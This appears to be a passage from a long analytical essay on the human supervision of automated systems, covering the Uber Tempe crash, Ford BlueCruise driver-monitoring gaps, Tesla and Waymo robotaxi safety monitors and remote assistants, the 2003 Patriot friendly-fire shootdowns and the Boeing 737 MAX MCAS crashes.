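The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Complacency is only part of the explanation, since she had put the phone in place before setting off. The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. It listed as further factors that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, had crossed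 outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had done too little to oversee testing.

Arizona let developers test without applying for permission. Under an order issued 17 days before the crash, only companies testing without anyone on board had to submit a statement that, among other things, their cars could reach a safe state by themselves after a failure. The state therefore treated a person's presence as a safeguard, regardless of what that person was doing. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts assess the plan before granting a permit.

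### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

The obvious remedy is to make safety drivers keep their eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested how much this helps. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid. The researchers reminded drivers to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and explicitly instructed them on the system's limits and their own responsibilities.

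The reminders kept drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Given the sample size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. The drivers perceived the obstacle, but after the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they did not understand that they had to act. Their situation awareness failed at the third level, projection. The researchers conclude that engagement depends on understanding the need for action, not just on keeping eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. They recommend that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part.

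Employers train professional safety drivers to expect mistakes, so the 28 per cent is not an estimate of how often those drivers would fail. Some participants may also have thought the bag was harmless, or trusted the researchers not to let them hit a car. But the result does show that gaze alone is not enough to predict whether a driver will intervene.

A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, is consistent with this. Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. Drivers using one responded to hazards significantly later than when they drove manually, and came closer to a collision. The study found no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at the hazard. Most were proactive when driving manually but tended to wait when using automation.

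### What driver monitoring misses

Ordinary car owners now do a similar job to Uber's safety drivers, without the training. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, as long as they keep watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved. The NTSB published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

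BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column. Software estimates her gaze direction from her eyes and head, and assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, instruments or central screen. If she looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car warns her. The warnings become more insistent if she does not look back, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

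In the cars that crashed, a 0.2-second glance at the windscreen reset the five-second clock. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 per cent of the journey looking away from the road without ever receiving a warning.

The San Antonio driver's behaviour was less extreme, but the same gap in the monitoring software allowed it. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, although he watched the road for only one second in total. He had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds.

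In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The software recorded her as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but an image from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen, because the phone lay in the same direction and was outside the camera's view.

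Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Warning for repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road needed to reset the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated looks away |
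| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

A system that met these criteria should have warned the San Antonio driver about his repeated glances. The NTSB recommended that U.S. regulators require monitoring that can detect such patterns and tell a look at the road from a look at a phone. It asked Ford to provide the same monitoring in its new vehicles. Ford told Newsday that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, but the monitoring in these two cars was not good enough to ensure that.

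Better gaze tracking would not help a driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to respond to it. In both Ford crashes, as in the test-track experiment, a vehicle ahead swerved away shortly before the Ford hit the stationary one. Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. This reduced false alarms, but the owner's manual did not mention this limitation. An owner whose car had slowed smoothly behind moving traffic all evening would have had little reason to expect it to ignore a parked vehicle.

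Manufacturers also can't easily count how often supervision fails. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The car's module that should have recorded the automation's behaviour saved nothing about the crash.

### New rules for Uber's test drivers

In 2015, three years before the Tempe crash, the engineering organisation SAE International published guidelines for testing automated cars on public roads, which covered the choice of routes and the training and oversight of safety drivers. According to the NTSB, the guidelines set no performance criteria or test procedures. A developer could follow them without finding out what share of hazards its drivers would catch.

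Uber suspended road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with new rules:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Time limit in the driver's seat | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Mandatory break | After 4.5 hours at most | After 2 hours |
| Checks on attention | Occasional reviews of video | Camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and notifies a supervisor |
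| Emergency braking | One-second delay; no hard braking if a crash was unavoidable | No delay; hard braking even if it can only soften the impact |

Newly hired drivers also had to complete at least 30 hours of instruction and assessment before operating a test car. The course covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres and communication between the two people on board. Existing drivers had to take at least 30 hours of extra training, and Uber added annual recertification. It also began to enforce its drug-testing policy, which it had applied only sporadically and had not used to test the Tempe driver even after the crash.

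The most useful changes relied less on one person's vigilance. Driving at 25 mph gave everyone more time to react, and Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests. The shorter shifts were an improvement, but two hours was still four times Bainbridge's half-hour rule of thumb for watching a quiet display. The second person also had to take notes, so the car did not have two full-time observers.

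Uber previously had data on where drivers were looking but seldom used it. The new camera gave supervisors this data regularly, but it did not show whether drivers would intervene in time. The NTSB said the second operator and live monitoring only began to address the failures in oversight.

Little public evidence existed about how other developers managed their drivers. The federal government invited companies to publish safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB wanted the government to require the assessments and to check whether each company monitored its operators adequately.

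### Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor. Tesla had moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, according to Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' keep crashing despite 'safety monitors'*. The monitor can stop the car with a switch. This makes intervening simpler, but a monitor in the passenger seat is badly placed to steer around an obstacle, and stopping does not help if another car is about to hit the robotaxi from behind.

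Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months to the federal road safety regulator, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That is one crash per 57,000 miles over roughly 800,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, describes this as nearly four times the rate for human drivers. The comparison is rough because, with so few crashes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Companies must also report minor collisions that ordinary drivers may never report, including those that somebody else caused.

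These figures describe the car and the monitor together. Electrek (2026) argues that the monitors presumably prevented further crashes, so the cars alone would have done worse. That is likely, but the crash reports don't show how much worse. There would be 14 crashes if the cars alone would have crashed 20 times and the monitors prevented six, a failure rate of 70 per cent. There would also be 14 if the cars alone would have crashed 1,000 times and the monitors prevented 986, a failure rate of only 1.4 per cent.

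To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know how often monitors stopped the car and what would probably have happened if they had not. Simulations based on the car's recordings could help answer the second question. Tesla's crash reports are a poor starting point because, according to TechSpot, they contain far less detail than other companies'.

Tesla has since begun to remove the monitors. In March 2026, Electrek counted about 35 cars in Austin with a monitor and one without, and the car without a monitor was limited to a small part of the service area. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) lists two collisions involving cars without monitors between mid-June and mid-July. In both, a human driver hit a stationary robotaxi. One month without a crash caused by the robotaxi is weak evidence of safety, particularly when the number of miles driven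 is unknown. If Tesla removes monitors first on the easiest routes, the unmonitored cars could have a better record than the monitored ones even if monitors are regularly preventing crashes elsewhere.

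## Remote staff who help driverless cars

When an empty driverless car reaches a closed road, the only person who can help it quickly may be in an office a thousand miles away. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, has remote staff on duty day and night. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from U.S. Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to Waymo and six other companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote operations work.

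### Advising a car and driving it

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path, while the car's software drives. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless lorry company, to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. An Aurora lorry acts on the remote staff's advice only if its software can find a safe way to do so.

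According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its remote staff normally give advice or change the route. As a last resort, they can take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool, which staff can use to move a stopped car off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

To test a remote driver, a company has to measure steering and braking over a delayed video link. To test a remote assistant, it has to check whether the assistant's answers are right and arrive in time. Waymo's assistants aren't on the loop, because they don't watch any car until it sends a request. An assistant is in the loop only if the car waits for an answer, as Motional's cars do when they stop and propose a plan for approval.

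### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a lorry that is blocking its lane. Waymo's letter to Markey describes what happens next in general terms:

1. The software cannot tell whether the lorry is parked or queuing, so it sends a request. Waymo's cars also send requests when the software could proceed confidently, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of task.
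3. She looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path round the lorry.
4. Meanwhile, the car stays in control. If the lorry drives off, the car can go on without her answer.
5. If her answer arrives in time, the software checks it against what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
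6. She goes back into a pool, and her next request may come from a different car.

Waymo says its cars get advice within "a matter of seconds" of requesting it, on average, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. It doesn't give the exact average or say how long the slowest answers take, which are the most likely to leave a car standing in traffic.

### What the companies disclose

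Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. In its letter, Waymo treats this ratio as confidential, although it can be calculated from the published figures. The ratio is a poor measure of workload because assistants share the requests and some cars are parked. It may also be out of date, since the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

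The published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often the cars get help. In February, the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could provide 252,000 seconds of help an hour, or about 10.5 seconds per mile. At ten seconds per answer, they could handle about one request per mile, but the actual rate could be as low as one request every thousand miles with the same staffing.

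*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures that the companies supplied in later correspondence. The delays in the table are the times taken to send information one way and do not include the time a person needs to think.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from U.S. centres, 250 from abroad (medians) | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
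| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle to staff, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Senator Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules where the cars drive and leaves collisions and other complex events to a team in the United States. A licence is weak evidence of skill at this job, because it doesn't show whether someone can interpret an unfamiliar junction from a video. Waymo could find out whether the assistants in the Philippines make more mistakes by comparing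 the share of wrong answers at each centre for the same type of request.

Waymo's remote assistants practise on recordings of real events and have to pass a test for each type of request. Supervisors then score them on correctness and handling time, but Waymo doesn't publish these scores. The two can conflict, since an assistant under pressure to answer quickly may look less carefully. All assistants recertify every six months, and any assistant who makes a mistake loses her certificate until she has retrained.

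In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, spending several days at one of its centres. The auditors examined training and daily operations, and checked that staff were assisting the cars and not driving them. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that the programme followed an industry guideline on remote assistance. An audit like this can show that a company has sound procedures and follows them, but it is much weaker evidence of how often staff are wrong. Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate.

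Working hours differ widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. After the fatal crash, Uber cut shifts to four hours for its safety drivers, who had to watch the road continuously. A remote assistant who waits for an alert is less likely to miss it than a safety driver is to miss a hazard, but she may misjudge what she sees late in a long night shift.

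### Joining a scene late

Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who could come in early to get a feel for the process, a remote assistant has only seconds to understand the situation. If a lorry driver waved the car back just before the request, the assistant may see only a stationary lorry and an empty lane beside it. Her perception would be accurate, but her comprehension and projection would be wrong because she had missed the driver's signal. She may also still be thinking about her previous request, perhaps about a car in another city with different road markings.

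Remote staff depend on what the car sends them. Zoox's staff can see what the car detects and what it plans to do next, and can hear its surroundings. Motional's staff receive data from the exterior cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin, so they would not hear a passenger explain that a police officer had just told the car to turn round.

Markey's office concentrates on transmission delay. It cites *Teleoperation*, a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues, as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, Tesla's limit, and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

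For remote assistance, the important delay is the time between the car capturing a scene and acting on advice about it. Suppose an assistant in the Philippines takes six seconds to decide. With a quarter of a second of delay in each direction, the car receives advice about a scene that is 6.5 seconds old, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved about nine metres. An assistant in Arizona who decided equally fast would save 0.2 seconds, in which the pedestrian walks less than 30 centimetres. The car's own check is supposed to deal with such changes, so testing that check is more useful than reducing the link delay by milliseconds.

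The drone pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment lost track of more as their fleet grew, but they could follow the same drones throughout a mission. A remote assistant has to make sense of a new situation with each request. She has less to keep track of but also less context, so the result doesn't apply directly to remote assistance.

A company could use the recordings it already has for training to test whether assistants make more mistakes when they can't see what happened before a request. Half the assistants would see each scene from the moment of the request, and the other half would also see the 20 seconds before it. If the second group made clearly fewer mistakes, a short replay might be worth the extra time. Testers would have to include that time when judging whether answers came soon enough.

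### Wrong advice about a school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a software fault that made Waymo's cars set off again too early after stopping for such a bus. According to Markey's office, a separate NTSB investigation published in March 2026 found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

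The office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether she was looking at an outdated picture, but neither has been established. Why the car followed the advice matters more, because all seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous suggestions.

That assurance is most convincing when the car can check the remote assistant's advice. For example, its sensors can detect a cyclist in the suggested path even if the assistant misses the cyclist. But if the car requests help because its software cannot determine whether a rule applies, the software has little basis for checking the answer. The human and the machine are then not independent safeguards, and multiplying their error rates would overstate the safety of the combination.

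Waymo says in its letter that it checks with every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths. A fuller test would also give the software false answers to factual questions, such as whether a bus's stop sign is out, and count how often the car acts on them. Markey asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly that it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

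### Cars that may never have asked for help

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The problems began that spring, when the cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists mostly software changes as remedies, but also "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter such a zone.

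The incidents continued, and Rivers counts eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. About a day later, a Waymo car tried to pass two highway patrol cars that were weaving across a San Francisco freeway to slow traffic, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's ban took effect on 11 November and cited both kinds of incident.

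None of these accounts mentions remote staff, so they provide no evidence that bad advice sent the cars into closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This suggests a different weakness in remote assistance. A car whose software doesn't recognise a closure may not send a request for help, and the assistants don't watch cars that haven't sent one.

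When a machine requests help automatically, the operator doesn't have to notice the problem, but the machine can do this only if it detects its own difficulty. Otherwise, the alert has to come from another source, such as a system that compares each car's position with a list of planned road closures. Even then, a car at 65 mph would travel 290 metres during a ten-second delay. To judge whether the spring remedy worked, investigators would need to know whether an assistant received an alert on 9 November, how long after the car had passed the cones it arrived, and whether she could stop the car.

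### When many cars stop at once

Fan-out, the estimate of how many robots one person can handle, assumes that the robots need help at different times. A city-wide fault breaks that assumption because many cars need help at once.

A company has 300 cars on the road and ten assistants. Each car sends a request every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes half a minute to handle:

Average number of busy assistants = 10 requests per minute × 0.5 minutes = 5

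Half the staff are free at a typical moment. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary as Erlang's standard queueing formula assumes, about 3.6 per cent of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is 0.2 seconds.

Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and 200 cars stop and send a request at the same moment. Ten assistants can answer 20 requests a minute, so the last car gets its answer after ten minutes. By then, the first cars have reached other dark junctions and sent new requests. Suppose each car drives for three minutes between junctions. Once the queue has settled down, the wait at each one is:

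Wait = (cars × handling time ÷ assistants) − driving time − handling time

Wait = (200 × 0.5 ÷ 10) − 3 − 0.5 = 6.5 minutes

The queue won't clear until the power returns or the company takes cars off the road. If the power cut lasts an hour, the share of assistants who are busy, averaged over the whole week, rises only from 50 to 50.3 per cent, so a manager who looked only at that average would see almost nothing wrong.

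Improving the software would help more than tripling the staff. Keeping up with these requests would take at least 29 assistants, but if the cars could cross nine out of ten dark junctions without help, only about three would be busy at a time once the first rush was over.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo's cars held up traffic at junctions. Waymo later said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that the cars sometimes requested confirmation. The surge in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion. Each request was a sensible precaution, but the company had not prepared for so many at once.

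Companies have some ways to limit such a queue. Waymo can move work to another centre if one fails, but that doesn't help much if all of them are busy. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more people or reduce the number of cars available to passengers. Cutting the number of cars prevents some new requests for help but doesn't free those that have already stopped. A realistic test would stop a large part of a simulated fleet at once and record the longest waits and what the cars blocked while they waited.

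### What regulators ask companies to show

California requires companies that test cars without a driver to have a communication link to the cars, train their remote operators, and certify that each operator has completed the training. Zoox's letter cites the state's training rule as one of the standards its programme meets.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving describes the job in more detail. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle's automation off. The vehicle has to propose possible manoeuvres, send the data needed to judge them and signal the need for a decision with enough time to spare. It must also refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The requirement for enough time is close to a time budget, but the law doesn't specify how much is enough, so somebody has to measure how long supervisors need.

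Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that runs vehicles with no user in charge needs a licence and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. This responsibility covers more than answering the vehicles' requests for help, so a company whose cars drove into closed lanes without asking for help would still have failed to detect the problem. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations.

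The International Maritime Organization bases its code for autonomous ships on the principle that every ship has a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. The master often has minutes to respond, compared with seconds in a car, but a master who joins late still has to work out what the other vessels are doing.

A company can meet requirements for training, a data link and a responsible person without showing how often its remote staff answer correctly or how long a vehicle waits for an answer at the worst times. Regulators would have to ask for those results separately.

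### Should companies publish how often people help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. His office argues that the public needs the figure to judge how autonomous the cars are, and that regulators need it to judge the risks. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and the delay on their link to the cars, and would require companies to report on their operations.

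Waymo objects in its letter that competitors could use the data to work out its engineering progress and expansion plans. It also considers the raw number of requests immaterial, since its cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility adds that companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead. A published league table could also favour cars that guess over cars that request help when their software is unsure.

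These are good reasons not to publish a count of requests on its own, but they don't justify publishing nothing. Partial figures can mislead too. Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. Without the total number of interactions, readers can't tell whether its cars need less help or need it for other reasons.

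Regulators could define the measures so that companies' figures are comparable: how many answers per thousand miles changed what the car did, how long cars waited for an answer in the slowest 1 per cent of requests, what share of answers was wrong, and how many wrong answers the car followed. The last two bear most directly on safety, and reveal less about a company's expansion plans than its total number of requests does. If the other figures are commercially sensitive, companies could give them to the regulator in confidence. Waymo already logs every interaction and scores its assistants' answers, so it already collects some of this data.

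## Patriot missiles and the Boeing 737 MAX: interventions assumed but not tested

Remote staff answer requests from driverless cars all day, so a company can count their mistakes. Serious failures on a missile battery or an airliner are much rarer, so designers have to judge in advance how a crew will respond. The U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system and Boeing's 737 MAX both relied on people to correct the machine's errors, although testing had not shown that ordinary crews were likely to do so. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

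### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery finds aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile after launch.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where mistakes in identification are more likely. John Hawley, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, calls the system's automatic rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators also had few ways to influence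 them. Early studies suggested that the mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an interception. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and Hawley believes that the Army became complacent. In 1992, he wrote a paper on what research into automation implied for air defence and urged caution, but he did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

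### Two friendly aircraft shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down in self-defence. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Hawley describes how a second shootdown happened anyway:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile.
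2. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. As it neared the expected target, the Patriot missile began searching with its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but it found a U.S. Navy F-18.

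The standby rule was supposed to leave the final decision to a person, but it worked only if everyone remembered that "ready" meant "fire". The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

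Neither Hawley nor the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, gives the number of seconds the crews had to act. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the second shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with specific authorisation from the Air Force. Hawley says there is often too little time to get this authorisation when a ballistic missile is approaching, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

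More time might not have helped the crews much, because they had little independent evidence to check. Friendly military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by answering a coded signal. The Defense Science Board found that this equipment performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data links to other radars were also weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".

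The crews had also trained to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine, almost certainly with success, and the board judged its missile defence a substantial success overall. The two shootdowns look very different depending on how a tester counts them:

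Share of friendly flights shot down = 2 ÷ 41,000 = 0.005%

Share of targets that were friendly = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) = 18%

The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 targets. Still, an operator who trusts the software because it is right about nearly every aircraft may be wrong to trust it when it selects a target to fire on. A test in which almost every target is an enemy missile would not reveal this. In its assessment for 2005, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

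According to Hawley, some of the same kinds of incident had also occurred in the Army's own operational tests after the 1991 war, so the failure was partly one of testing and partly one of ignoring the results. Hawley blames a development process in which most evaluation comes just before formal reviews, when the system is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money to redesign it. *Machine Failing* (2024) also traces the Patriot shootdowns, one of its four cases of military accidents, to flaws in acquisition and software development.

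### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tend to push the nose further up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS operated when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). One faulty sensor was therefore enough to trigger it.

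Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The NTSB used the preliminary accident reports to compare three flights on which a sensor failed:

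| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several MCAS inputs, used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, then cut it off again | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but the last few times only partly | Crashed; 189 deaths |
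| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered MCAS twice, the first time only partly; used the cutout switches, but apparently turned the motor back on | Crashed; 157 deaths |

On all three flights, the same sensor error also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and alerts flagged both disagreements. The pilots faced several apparent problems, and no single alert indicated that a sensor had failed and that MCAS was responding to it.

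### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer assesses what could fail and how bad the consequences would be. Boeing made four assumptions about a crew facing an unintended movement of the controls:

- The crew would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
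- The pilot would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve any heavy force on the control column.
- The crew would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. On this basis, it rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four levels of severity, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design, procedures and training had to provide. Assuming without testing that pilots would cope could therefore leave them with fewer safeguards if they did not. In a later proposal quoted by FlightGlobal, the European Union's aviation authority, EASA, said that whether the crew's actions have the expected effect "directly affects the classification".

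Boeing did check the hazard with pilots in a simulator, moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. But Boeing did not simulate a failed sensor, so there was no stick shaker and no disagreement between airspeed or altitude readings. The company told the NTSB that the test concerned the pilots' response to the stabiliser movement, whatever its cause.

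The moving stabiliser was the only thing wrong in the simulator. This would have been a reasonable test if the cause of the movement made no difference to what the pilots saw and heard, but a faulty sensor made a great deal of difference. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to pick out the stabiliser's movement from several competing signs of trouble. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

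The description of the failure was also misleading. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure. But on the accident flights, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds, stopped when the pilots countered it and started again five seconds after they finished. A pilot who countered it successfully might well conclude that the problem was over.

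The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. U.S. rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occur at once, but a 2002 study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB asked the FAA to have Boeing and other manufacturers reconsider their assessments with all the alerts included. It also asked the FAA to develop a standard method for validating assumptions about pilots and to require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most.

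### Would better crews have coped?

A defender of either system could reply that well-trained crews would have prevented these deaths. The best evidence for this is that, on the previous flight, another Lion Air crew landed the same aircraft with the same fault. On Patriot, even Hawley agrees that the crews' training was too short. The Army's own board criticised the training's reliance on "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out procedures rather than to question the system's output.

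But the Lion Air crew who landed did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. They countered MCAS several times before they noticed the pattern, turned the motor back on after cutting it off, and worked through three checklists. All three crews handled the failure differently. Three crews are too few to estimate how many airline crews would succeed, but their responses cast doubt on an assessment that depends on immediate recognition. Such confusion also extends beyond these airlines and Boeing. After an Air France Airbus crashed in 2009, French investigators concluded that its succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

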